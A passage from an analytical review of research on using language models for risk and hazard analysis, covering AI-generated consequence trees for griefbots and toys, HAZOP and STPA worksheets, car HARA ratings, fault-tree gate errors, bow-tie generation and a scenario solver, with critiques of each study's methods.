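Their reasons for rejecting risks are more informative than the percentage. Some risks were generic, such as data breaches, which can happen with any AI product. Others described a real problem that the product was unlikely to cause. One leader doubted that griefbots could make social cohesion collapse, and another thought it was a stretch to blame the companies that make them for suicide rates. "Changes in family values" was too vague to assess. Some harms affected individuals or families without spreading further. One item, an expansion of international health services, didn't look like a harm,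 so the step that separates risks from benefits had probably misclassified it.

The doubts about whether the product causes an outcome are the most serious for a consequence tree, because if it doesn't, a safeguard on the product won't prevent that outcome. A vague branch can be rewritten, and a generic one may still belong in a general checklist.

The leaders also described the agents' lists as broad, and one said that a few of the risks were new to them. Starting from a list spared them a blank page. They then added 19 risks that they thought were missing, including:

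- a child tells the toy about abuse, and no adult or agency ever hears of it;
- children grieve when a company discontinues a toy they have become attached to;
- griefbots take over funeral arrangements from families and religious communities;
- someone uses private data about a death for blackmail;
- a grey market in drugs grows up around the death app.

These risks are mostly more concrete than the agents' risks, and a product team could act on several of them. For example, the toy's makers could decide what it should do when a child reports abuse, but they would find it harder to decide what to do about the agents' "erosion of democratic discourse".

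Some of the leaders' 19 additions overlap with the agents' lists. For example, the leaders added governments using the death app to pressure vulnerable groups, but the agents had already listed "systemic coercion pressures" on vulnerable populations. On the matching scale described earlier, the agents' broader version would score a 4, so it should count as a match only if a reader could tell from it which safeguard to check. A few additions, such as the complaint that policy debates overlook people's everyday experience of dying, aren't really consequences of a product.

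The true number of gaps could still be well above 19. The leaders looked for missing risks after they had gone through a long list, and the car experiments by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed how easily people overlook what a tree leaves out. If the leaders had written their own lists first, the researchers could also have measured how much of those lists the agents covered.

### How fair the comparison was

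The agents' third prompt asked for systemic consequences and defined the term. The raters' cards also defined systemic risk, so the agents had in effect been told how their work would be judged. Of the 31 griefbot risks, 15 contain some form of "global", "international" or "worldwide".

Fröhling and colleagues describe the human task as brainstorming first-, second- and third-order consequences, with pop-up instructions for each round. They say the website mirrored the agents' pipeline. But a third-order consequence is the third link in a chain and can still concern one person. Several answers about the griefbot suggest that participants understood the question this way, including "I would make worse decisions in my life" and "I would be more emotionally stunted". If participants weren't told to consider effects on the whole of society as clearly as the agents were, part of the gap comes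 from the instructions. A fair test would give participants and agents the same third-round question.

The use of different raters for the agent and human risks adds another uncertainty, because each rater judges a risk only against others from the same source. A rater who has just read about the collapse of national health systems might find a widower's loneliness less serious than would a rater who has been reading about bored schoolchildren. This could shift the results in either direction. The seven leaders rated both sources, but they are too few to settle the question. The study could have mixed the two sets and given them to the same raters at no extra cost.

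The researchers also dropped any rater who didn't call a sample risk systemic. They did this to check that raters understood the definition, but it also removed people who interpreted it more strictly. Both groups of raters went through the same check, so it probably raised the percentages for both agents and people, but its effect on the gap between them is less certain.

Hiding the source of the risks may not have worked well, because the styles are so different. The agents wrote in the language of management reports, with phrases such as "regulatory fragmentation" and "market volatility". Their entries also named a further impact, which the 84 participants' listed risks do not. This addition could have made the agents' risks seem more severe and more detailed. Rewriting both sets in one plain format, with a further impact either in every entry or in none, would have removed these differences.

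The number of runs seems to matter less. Fröhling and colleagues ran the pipeline 30 times per product, mainly to check its stability, but the lists the experts rated had only 25 to 32 risks each. One run produces about that many risks for the toy, and an average run produces more for the griefbot. So the comparison looks closer to six agents against six experts or six laypeople than to 30 runs against a handful of people.

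But the six people worked alone rather than as an expert panel. When a group fills in a Futures Wheel together, participants hear one another's answers and can build on them, so the study can't show whether the agents would do better than a well-run workshop. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) found that teams given agent-generated risks to start with identified more second- and third-order risks than teams given practitioners' risks. This supports using agents to give a team a starting point, but it doesn't show that agents could replace the team.

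### What the agents and people each missed

The study measured breadth by sorting risks into political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal categories. For the griefbot, 44% of the agents' risks were social and 34% legal, with the rest spread over three other categories. Among people working without AI, 89% of laypeople's risks and 88% of experts' risks were social. This difference is the clearest evidence that the agents considered a wider range of risks, although a list can include many categories and still miss the most important risk in each.

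Neither the agents nor the 84 participants identified an environmental risk for any product. A leader identified one, the electronic waste from mass-produced toys. An estimate based on the overlap between agents and participants would have missed this shared gap.

Reading the lists side by side shows a few gaps. One layperson wrote that a griefbot could skew actual memories, presumably of the dead person, and an expert wrote that it might create negative feelings about them. Neither idea appears among the agents' 31 griefbot risks. The agents listed fraud using AI avatars and legal disputes over data, which the people working without AI didn't. Matching every item this way would have shown what share of the people's items the agents also listed, and vice versa.

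A tree that covers an expert's whole list might still leave out much of what goes wrong in practice. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared the risks that researchers emphasize with recorded AI incidents. Governance, effects on society and threats to human agency were prominent in the research, but together they accounted for fewer than 15% of the incidents. The agents' lists also lean toward society-wide risks of this kind. But incident records contain few slow harms, so a team assessing social consequences should compare its tree with both expert lists and incident records.

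The ratings also don't test the middle of each branch, because the raters' cards showed the product, the risk and a possible impact but not the first- and second-order steps between them. A rater could find overloaded courts plausible because courts are often overloaded, without considering whether griefbots would produce enough lawsuits to make a difference. Testing causal soundness would require showing raters the whole branch and asking them about each link, including how widely people would have to use the product for the next step to follow.

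Fröhling and colleagues suggest starting future wheels from everyday experience, such as a grieving family that relies on a griefbot, and working up to effects on society. They also recommend using agents for breadth and people to judge plausibility. Starting from one family would make plausibility easier to judge, because a psychologist or a probate lawyer could check the early links against cases they have seen.

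## Hazard lists for engineered systems compared with engineers' work

Engineers can check a hazard list against drawings, maintenance records and their experience of similar plants, which makes engineered systems a better test of generated branches than social forecasts are. Results depend a lot on how people use the model. When experts questioned ChatGPT's answers at every step, the combined list contained every unsafe action in two published analyses, plus some new ones. At most 37% of scenarios were valid when four models wrote whole worksheets alone. Models from 2026 write convincing descriptions of car hazards, but a few simple rules judged severity and controllability better than most of the models' attempts did.

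### What a HAZOP row and an STPA entry contain

In the fuel tank example, suppose the pump should fill the tank to 90% and then stop. The HAZOP guide word "more" turns this into a deviation, and the team fills in a row:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More fuel than intended | The pump's automatic stop fails | The tank overflows and the fuel may ignite | Alarm; operator's rounds | Add a separate sensor that shuts off the pump's engine |

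The team then tries "less", "no" and "reverse", and moves on to the next part. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) presents a workflow that fills in the same five columns and produces about 200 rows in 20 minutes.

STPA looks at control instead. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP, fault trees and bow-ties rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete, now that computers run so much of a plant. Take a car's automatic emergency brake. The losses to prevent are injury and damage to property. In the control structure, a controller receives sensor signals and sends commands to the brakes. The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe:

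| Type of unsafe action | Brake command |
|---|---|
| Not given | The car is about to hit something and no command comes |
| Given when it causes harm | The car brakes on a clear road and the driver behind runs into it |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The command comes too late to prevent the crash |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The brakes release before the car has slowed enough |

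The last step is to find causal scenarios for each unsafe action. For the first row, spray from a truck might hide the car ahead from the radar, so the controller treats the road as clear even though no part has broken.

STPA quickly becomes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 causal scenarios. In its framework, engineers define the losses, hazards and control structure, and the model drafts the rest.

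### How many of the generated hazards were valid

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of a plant's pipes, valves and sensors. Each model had to write the entire HAZOP worksheet from a standard prompt. The researchers then compared the results with a worksheet that experts had prepared.

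All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, measured by F1, which combines the share of a model's output that matches the worksheet with the share of the worksheet that the model reproduces. But only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Invalid scenarios can still score well because their wording can be close to that of valid ones. "The valve sticks shut and pressure rises upstream" and "the valve sticks shut and pressure rises downstream" differ by one word, but in a given pipe perhaps only one of them can happen. A risk team should therefore ignore similarity scores unless someone has also checked the scenarios.

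Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate, 37%, only about 13 of them would be valid, and an engineer would have to find and remove more than 20. Llama's worksheets cost about one cent each, so nearly all the expense is in the checking. If Liang and Sin's 200 rows were valid at the same rates, reviewers would have to reject 126 to 162 of them. Their multi-step workflow may do better, but they had no industrial reference worksheets to test it against.

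The safeguards in Lee and colleagues' study were mostly procedural. For the fuel tank, an example would be "train operators to watch the level" instead of an automatic shut-off. Instructions like these fit almost any plant, and they fail when people are tired or busy.

More elaborate prompts may help. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) split the analysis of a portable water production system into several prompts with worked examples, and had people who knew the system review the results. They present the model as support for early hazard identification, a more modest aim than producing a finished worksheet.

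The first tests also gave mixed results. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT 78 yes-or-no questions about three versions of a water heater, such as whether a command given too early could overheat the water. They classified every word of the answers and found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers and something incorrect in 59%. The share of incorrect words rose with the heater's complexity, from 11% to 17% and then to 36% for the most complex version, which still had only a few valves, a heat exchanger and a controller.

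### What models found that engineers had missed

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, provide the best evidence that a model can add to engineers' work. They took two STPA analyses that human experts had already published. One covered automatic emergency braking, and the other covered a system that adjusts customers' electricity use when the grid is under strain. They then tried three ways of working with ChatGPT:

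- One request: the experts named the system and the method, and ChatGPT did the whole analysis.
- Step by step without feedback: the experts sent a request for each STPA step but didn't question the answers.
- Step by step with feedback: the experts examined each answer, applied their own knowledge and used the result to write the next request.

The single request produced some unsafe actions that the published analyses lacked but missed others that they contained. Both step-by-step methods listed everything in the published analyses and more. The version with feedback did best but took the most time and skill. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* likewise warns that one-line requests give inconsistently structured lists that are hard to trace.

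The version with feedback measures what the experts and ChatGPT did together, so we can't attribute all the extra items to ChatGPT. The published analyses were also easy to add to. The one for emergency braking lists only four unsafe actions for the brake command, and its authors had no chance to extend it. A fairer test would give a second group of engineers the same published list and the same number of hours, but without ChatGPT, and compare what each group added.

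Prompt wording also affected the results. Qi and colleagues tested prompts on 38 control actions in the electricity system. A prompt that named the controller, the control action and the types of unsafe action raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points over a plain question. But with this prompt, ChatGPT correctly identified 1.5 fewer unsafe actions per control action than with a general prompt that told it to act as a safety expert. A team using the narrower prompt would have fewer wrong answers to discard, but would start with fewer valid branches.

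Unlike Diemert and Weber, the study found no significant effect of system complexity. This is weak evidence that complexity has no effect, because the simplest group had only five control actions and the estimate was very uncertain. The true difference between the simplest and most complex systems could have been anywhere from about two fewer correctly identified unsafe actions per control action to nearly three more.

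Other studies also favor working with the model over letting it work alone. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM without help. FRAM (functional resonance analysis method) maps the functions that make up everyday work and looks for ordinary variations that cause trouble when they coincide. For example, a doctor's rounds might run late on the day the hospital pharmacy closes early, so a patient misses a dose. ChatGPT's answers were generally more complete than Gemini's and closer to the requested format, but neither model applied systems thinking or followed up on its own earlier answers. This is a serious flaw in an STPA analysis, where each step depends on the one before, because causal scenarios that ignore the control structure only list things that can go wrong.

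In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton were more positive than Kaya and colleagues after using Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) and ChatGPT interactively on examples from healthcare and aviation. Their study was exploratory, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in the Development of Safety* (Seldon, 2025) compared model-written hazard analyses, safety goals and safety requirements with those of experienced engineers for relevance, completeness and compliance with safety principles. It concluded that models can improve documentation, traceability and knowledge transfer, but shouldn't replace the engineers. Better documentation is useful, but it doesn't ensure that an analysis includes the worst hazard.

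For consumer products, *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* reports that ChatGPT generally did better on open-ended tasks, such as brainstorming ways a product could fail. Product safety professionals rated its output for six products, and some of it had errors and inconsistencies. A wrong idea does little harm in a brainstorm, where someone will discuss it, but it could do more in a finished FMEA table that people use without rechecking.

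### Generic hazards and wrong facts

Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, gave the latest version of ChatGPT at the time the *STPA Handbook* and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. In STPA, a hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system, such as the satellite entering an unrecoverable orbit. ChatGPT instead listed component failures, starting with a malfunction in the thermal control system. When Thomas asked it to try again, it listed more component failures, along with a claim that they followed the handbook.

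Thomas got two hazards from ChatGPT after two hours and 22 prompts. Thomas estimates that a person new to STPA would need 20 to 30 minutes to learn it and 10 to 20 minutes to do the same part of the analysis, with one to three rounds of expert review. When corrected, ChatGPT changed only the words Thomas pointed out and left related mistakes in place. Thomas helped to develop STPA and used simple prompts in a single session, so other users might have got more from ChatGPT. But Thomas found that the wrong answers would look reasonable to someone without STPA training, which is a concern for any team that hopes a model will make up for missing expertise.

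Newer models write more fluently but still leave out details that matter. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 HARA cases from industrial car projects. Every case involved the same fault, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speed and traffic varied. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, described the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk in 1,000 test cases. Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, then scored their answers against the engineers'. Its scores closely tracked those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 answers.

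Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible hazard descriptions, but the models scored high only for naming the people at risk. Every model scored at least 0.956 out of 1 on this when the prompt gave three examples and didn't ask for written reasoning. When the prompt gave the same examples but asked for reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell to 0.680. For the chain of events leading to the accident, the best score was 0.200. These scores measure agreement with the engineers' text, so a plausible description can still score badly if it leaves out important details.

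In one case, a car traveling at 40 km/h is 33 meters behind another moving at 20 km/h. The engineers wrote that the rear car unexpectedly produces drive force on a downhill road and hits the car 33 meters ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. It left out the distance, which affects how long the driver has to react. It also left out the slope, but the scenario as printed doesn't mention one. If the model received the same text, the engineers' reference contained a fact the model wasn't given, and part of its low score was unfair.

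A correct answer can also include a false explanation. Diemert and Weber asked ChatGPT whether opening the water heater's inflow valve too early could make the outgoing water hotter than 90°C. ChatGPT correctly said no, but added that the inflow doesn't affect the temperature. Cold water flowing in cools the tank, so an engineer who accepted that explanation might overlook the opposite case, in which the valve opens too late and the heater warms water that should have been cooled.

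Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe models that cite safety standards that don't apply or don't exist, and write requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Their STPA tool scans the text for vague wording and blocks the PDF report until an engineer fixes the errors or records a reason for overriding the check. Such checks can't catch a false claim about what a valve does.

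### Missed interactions

Software can at least force a model to go through every combination on a list. Tetteh and colleagues' tool creates an empty slot for each pairing of a control action with one of the four types of unsafe action. The model must fill in each slot or explain why that pairing doesn't apply. In tests with models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system.

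The analysis can miss hazards even when every slot is filled, because the tool makes the slots from a control structure that the model itself writes. If the model leaves out a controller, the tool creates no slots for it. The tool also skips the causal scenarios of a full STPA and goes straight from unsafe actions to the requirements that should prevent them. For the fuel tank, it could list "the alarm does not sound" and "the operator does not stop the pump" as separate entries without showing that one power cut can cause both.

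Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested a simpler kind of interaction. The models read sensor values from a room along with the limit for each sensor. In one scenario, carbon monoxide was at 56 parts per million against a limit of 70, and carbon dioxide, fine particles and organic vapors were also at about 80% of their limits. Occupational safety standards deal with mixtures by dividing each reading by its limit and adding the results:

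56/70 + 1640/2000 + 44/55 + 810/1000 = 3.23

A total above 1 calls for precautions, even though no reading exceeds its own limit. Iqbal ran 60 scenarios on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek, Kimi and Llama 3.1 8B, for a total of 1,800 answers. When a single reading was over its limit, all five models almost always noticed, with scores of 0.975 to 1.000. When several readings were high but within their limits, the models usually called the room safe. The scores for recommending the right action show how much this varied between models:

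| Model | One reading over its limit | Several high, none over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.283 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.769 | 0.167 |
| DeepSeek | 0.764 | 0.592 |
| Kimi | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.076 | 0.017 |

Gemini is the clearest case of a model that did well when one reading was over its limit but missed the combination. DeepSeek often recommended the right steps in both situations, so Iqbal's conclusion that all the models gave few or no warnings is too strong. Kimi and Llama rarely recommended the right action even for a single reading over its limit, so their low scores in the last column don't show a specific problem with combinations.

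Some of the scoring is also doubtful. Iqbal says the models correctly described each reading as within its limit, but in these scenarios they scored no higher than 0.292 on the question about individual limits. A separate question about whether precautions were necessary was marked so strictly that no model scored above 0.242, even when a reading was clearly over its limit. The formula is also meant for substances with similar effects on the body, and carbon monoxide and fine particles may not qualify. The table is therefore better evidence than the question about precautions, but an occupational hygienist should check the expected answers.

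The five models were old or small by 2026 standards, and newer ones may do better. A monitoring system doesn't need a newer model to get the sum right, because ordinary software can calculate it and pass the result to the model. This works only for interactions that already have a formula, and nobody had one for the power cut.

### Inconsistent risk ratings

ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, has a table that converts the three HARA ratings into a safety level. The ratings are for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability. The levels run from A to D, with D requiring the strictest safety work. Events below A are labeled QM, for quality management, and need only ordinary quality control.

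GPT-5.5 did best in Wu and colleagues' test, with a macro-F1 score of 0.261 out of 1 for the safety level. Macro-F1 gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a model can get many cases right by choosing QM, the most common level, too often.

In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 meters in front of a car that is already slowing from 40 km/h. The engineers rated the event easy to control, which gives level B. A model gave the same exposure and severity ratings but rated the event very hard to control, which gives level D. That mistake would lead to a lot of unnecessary safety work.

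Underrating a hazard is more dangerous than overrating it. With only examples in the prompt, the nine models together labeled 14.9% of the events at levels A to C as QM. When the prompt also asked them to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. For level C, the highest in the collection, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Asking for written reasoning thus made the models much more likely to dismiss a real risk, though it may make their ratings look more careful.

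Wu and colleagues also compared the models with a simple set of rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. They tested nine models with two prompts each, making 18 combinations. The rules did better than 12 of these on severity and 13 on controllability, but better than only five on the safety level and worse than all 18 on exposure. A team could write similar rules for its own system and send a case to an engineer whenever the rules and the model give different ratings.

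Two independent reviewers agreed on about 90% of the reviewed annotations, and a senior engineer then settled the rest. Disagreement between experts therefore can't explain most of the models' errors. All the cases involve the same fault, so the results may not apply to steering or battery hazards.

### Whether the models had already seen the answers

Qi and colleagues compared ChatGPT's output with two analyses that had already been published, so both may have been in its training data. If they were, matching every published unsafe action was partly a test of memory. This is less of a concern for the extra unsafe actions, although they could have come from other published studies of similar systems.

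Raeisdanaei and colleagues report high accuracy for GPT-4o on a case from the *STPA Handbook*. The handbook is public and includes the worked analysis, which GPT-4o may have seen in training, so the result may not carry over to a company's unpublished design. Training data can also make answers worse. Thomas noticed phrases in ChatGPT's satellite analysis that seemed to come from public examples, some of which were outdated or wrong from the start.

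Wu and colleagues' cases came from companies' project files, which makes it less likely that the models had seen them in training. They have since released the collection, so future models may train on it and score higher without being any better at hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA).

An unpublished reference analysis can also be poor, and a model that copied it perfectly would still score 100% for coverage. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded STPA project. The project team were talented engineers, but they had no formal STPA training and no experienced facilitator. The auditors checked 70 items against SAE J3307, an STPA standard from March 2025. They gave 57 items a score of zero, meaning that the team hadn't addressed them at all, and gave none full marks. The standard came out too late to guide all of the work,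 but Thomas and Young still found the analysis incorrect and incomplete.

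## Fault trees and event trees whose logic can be checked

Software can do part of the checking for a tree, whereas engineers have to check a hazard list item by item. It can confirm that the branch probabilities at each node of an event tree sum to one, and work out from a fault tree exactly which combinations of failures cause the accident. Tests from 2024 to 2026 suggest that language models are better at finding a system's components than at working out how their failures combine. The best results came from models that filled in a fixed form from well-organized documents.

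### Gates and minimal cut sets

The unwanted event at the top of a fault tree is called the top event, and the failures at the bottom are called basic events. A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event leaves a combination that is no longer enough.

The fuel tank's fault tree has an AND gate at the top and an OR gate below it for the two alarm faults, which gives two minimal cut sets:

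- overfill, stuck switch, missed level;
- overfill, broken horn, missed level.

An overfill with both alarm faults and a missed level also causes a spill, but that combination isn't minimal, because either fault alone silences the alarm.

Another engineer might start from the two alarm faults and put an OR gate at the top, joining "spill with a stuck switch" and "spill with a broken horn". Under each of these, an AND gate joins the overfill, the corresponding alarm fault and the missed level. This tree has three gates instead of two, and six boxes at the bottom instead of four. But it has the same two minimal cut sets, so both trees describe the same accidents.

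A change to one gate can matter much more. Suppose the owners fit two shut-off valves to the fill line, and either can stop the flow. The valves fail to stop an overfill only if valve 1 sticks AND valve 2 sticks, so the only minimal cut set contains both. If someone draws an OR gate instead, the tree still lists the right valves, but it now has two minimal cut sets with one valve in each, so either valve sticking would count as a failure. If each valve sticks one time in 100, independently of the other, the calculated chance of failure rises about 200-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.0199.

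### Wrong gates in GPT-4's trees

GPT-4 made mistakes like this in tests at the University of York. In *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024) gave the model instructions for failure analysis and short descriptions of four systems: a gas leak response, tank overfill protection, aircraft wheel brakes and a cabin air supply. They analyzed each system 15 to 20 times.

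The cabin air supply includes two air-conditioning packs, and losing either one disables that part of the supply, so the fault tree needs an OR gate there. GPT-4 used an AND gate, even though it correctly described the system as needing both packs. Clegg and colleagues suspect that the word "both" caused the error. They had GPT-4 write several similar examples, and it analyzed none of them correctly.

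For the gas leak system, GPT-4 made the opposite mistake. Detection fails only if both sensors fail, but GPT-4 always used an OR gate. The pack error makes a system look safer than it is, and the sensor error makes it look more dangerous, so a fixed safety margin can't correct for wrong gates.

The researchers usually expected to need five to ten attempts at correction, and the errors could change when they repeated an analysis. With the tank, general requests to expand the analysis changed nothing. The tree improved after a researcher named two events and asked whether an AND gate should join them, but it still left out a push button. Giving such a hint requires already knowing the answer. Even so, most users in the research group preferred correcting a flawed draft to drawing the whole tree by hand.

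### From documents to a tree by fixed rules

A team can avoid some of these errors by not letting the language model choose the gates. *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, PSAM 18, July 2026) describes a method for this. The model reads a system's documents and fills in a schema, a structured description with five levels: functions, configurations, systems, components and failure modes. It picks the failure modes from a standard list, such as "fails to start" and "fails to run" for a pump. It also standardizes names so one pump doesn't appear as two.

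Analysts then review the schema on a web page, where they can add missing items, correct relationships and exclude anything they doubt. Once they approve it, software builds the tree using fixed rules. If a flow path needs all of its components, their failures go under an OR gate, because any single failure breaks the path. If several paths can each perform the same function, their failures go under an AND gate, because the function is lost only when all the paths fail.

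One example in the paper is a cooling system with two redundant paths, each containing a pump and a heat exchanger. If each component can fail in only one way, the rules give four minimal cut sets, each pairing a component from one path with a component from the other.

To test a generated tree, Kim and colleagues propose comparing its minimal cut sets with those of an expert's tree. Precision is the share of the generated cut sets that appear in the expert's tree, and recall is the generated tree's coverage of the expert's cut sets. For the cooling system, two possible mistakes would score as follows:

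| Mistake | Generated cut sets | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 pairs | 100% | 100% |
| One heat exchanger left out | 2 pairs | 100% | 50% |
| OR instead of AND at the top | 4 single failures | 0% | 0% |

The tree in the last row has every component and two of its three gates right, but none of its cut sets match. To help analysts find the cause, the method also measures the overlap between unmatched cut sets as the number of events they share divided by the number in either. For example, "pump 1 fails" and "pump 1 and pump 2 fail" score 0.5, which helps the analyst notice that the second pump is missing.

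This comparison can be too strict. If the expert separates "fails to start" from "fails to run" and the generated tree has only "pump fails", no cut set with that pump will match, although both trees may be sound. The scores also give every cut set equal weight, even though a single failure that causes the accident by itself usually matters more than a combination of four failures.

The fixed rules can't correct a misreading either. If the model records the two air-conditioning packs as alternatives, the software will produce the same wrong AND gate as GPT-4 did, unless an analyst notices the error in the schema. Kim and colleagues report no test results for the method but plan to try it on nuclear case studies.

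### Five models of one reactor cooling system

Another PSAM 18 paper, *LLM-Based Retrieval-Augmented Construction of Dynamic Master Logic Models for System Diagnostics* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2026), did test a similar approach. The researchers used GPT-4o to model an emergency cooling system at Millstone Point Unit 1, a decommissioned nuclear plant. Their model shows what has to work instead of what can fail, so its AND and OR gates are the reverse of those in a fault tree. It has five layers: goals, functions, subfunctions, components and the conditions each component must meet. At each layer, software retrieves relevant passages from the plant's documents, and GPT-4o uses them to write the next layer.

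*Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2026), a longer paper on the same system, compares five runs with a reference model. Every run found all the goals, functions and subfunctions and linked them correctly. Each run missed about one to three components and two to six success conditions. Gates were harder to get right. In the densest part of the model, where subfunctions depend on components, between 88.9% and 96.3% of the gates were correct, so one to three in every 27 were wrong.

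A single wrong gate could make a tree miss a serious weakness or show one that doesn't exist, and we can't tell from these results whether any did. Marandi and colleagues acknowledge that a matching structure doesn't guarantee the same logic, and they didn't compare cut sets. They combined the scores into an "integrity score", which averaged 90.4 out of 100 when the model expanded one item at a time and 86.4 when it expanded 15 together. The score depends on weights the researchers chose, so a score of 90 doesn't mean the model is 90% safe to use.

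The documents were probably also more helpful than most. They came from a 1983 reliability analysis of the plant, which Modarres co-wrote, so the people who wrote them had already considered how the system could fail. The researchers also standardized the component names before giving the text to GPT-4o. They estimate that the method cuts several months of work to a few days, but they base this on limited experience and didn't time experts doing the same job.

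### Bow-tie diagrams from FMEA tables

Well-organized source material made an even bigger difference for bow-ties. Venkatesh, Oudmans and Zurfluh, in *ACE*, used three small open models (Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters) to turn FMEA tables from a US Navy handbook into bow-tie diagrams. They compared the models' diagrams for a sensor, a valve assembly and a shaft with an expert's.

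Llama 3 with strict instructions did best, with F1 scores of 0.94 for the items in the diagram and 0.93 for the links between them. The weakest of the six setups in the final comparison scored 0.81 and 0.58. The researchers had chosen these six as each model's two best, so untested prompts would probably do worse. Specifying the output precisely in the prompt mattered far more than temperature.

An FMEA table already has labeled columns for failures, causes and effects, so the models mostly had to move entries to the right places. They did much worse when the researchers gave them prose about a seal. Five experts rated the accuracy of the resulting bow-tie diagrams between 1.2 and 3.0 out of 5, depending on the setup. The models often put a cause in the middle of the diagram, where the loss of control belongs. One diagram included damage to shafts, although the seal has no shaft. Some prompts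 told the models to insert a placeholder if they found no entry, which encouraged them to fill every position.

With tables, each setup produced identical diagrams, including any mistakes, in ten runs with different random seeds. One Mistral setup left the same control out of the sensor's bow-tie diagram in all ten runs.

### Following a finished tree

A model can also struggle to use a tree that is already correct. In *JFTA-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a complete fault tree and had them diagnose faults by questioning a simulated user. The benchmark has 126 trees averaging 140 nodes. Experts wrote three of them, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the others for experts to review. The 3,130 cases average about 41 turns each. The user answers vaguely and withdraws an earlier statement partway through. To pass, the model has to find every fault and propose the right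 repairs within a limited number of turns.

The researchers tested five models on 372 of the cases:

| Model | All cases | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 70.5% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 65.6% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 56.6% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.4% | 55.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 34.4% | 24.6% |

Only three cases separate Gemini from Claude, so their order means little. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. For every model except Qwen, nearly half or more of the errors were in planning, such as asking again about a part of the tree that the user had already discussed. Sometimes a model had already settled in its written reasoning whether the fault was present but still didn't move on.

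Ordinary software can keep track of which faults the user has ruled out and pick the next question. Marandi and colleagues similarly use a language model to interpret the user's question and choose a tool, then use conventional code to trace the failure through the model of the plant.

### Searching a hand-written model with Polyscene

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) generates scenarios without a language model. An analyst writes a domain model, which lists every kind of event, what must be true before it can happen and what it changes. A solver then searches all sequences of events up to a set length, here five, and returns one scenario for each reachable outcome.

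The solver rejects contradictory scenarios. In an example based on the 1973 oil crisis, an embargo can last only while the oil producers' cartel is united, so it cannot continue after the cartel splits. Each step a country or company takes must also serve its goals, respond to another's action or prepare for a step that does either. A language model writing freely has no such constraints, so it could describe the cartel splitting and still have the embargo continue.

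The first case study covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The domain model has 65 kinds of action, and the starting situation is that of January 1, 2021. The solver found eight outcomes, which put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war. Three of those pairs had fought by January 1, 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine hadn't, nor had Russia and the United States. None of the other ten pairs went to war.

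The solver's result is less impressive than it first looks, because the starting situation already marked seven of the 15 pairs as tense or hostile, and all five of the solver's pairs were among them. Five pairs picked at random from those seven would include all three wars about 29% of the time, compared with about 2% for five picked from all 15. The researchers also wrote the model after the wars. They used starting data from before 2021, but their knowledge of later events could have influenced which actions they included.

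A scenario can reach the right outcome by the wrong route. In the one that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support, even though the starting situation lists Iran as hostile to Ukraine. The solver also missed two of the three overlaps between the wars. It found Iran fighting Israel and the United States at the same time, but didn't combine either war with the one in Ukraine. With a budget of seven events, it did combine the Russia-Ukraine war with the war between Iran and the United States.

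The second case study asks how disruptions to four shipping routes could affect a company waiting for supplies. The solver found three outcomes for each route:

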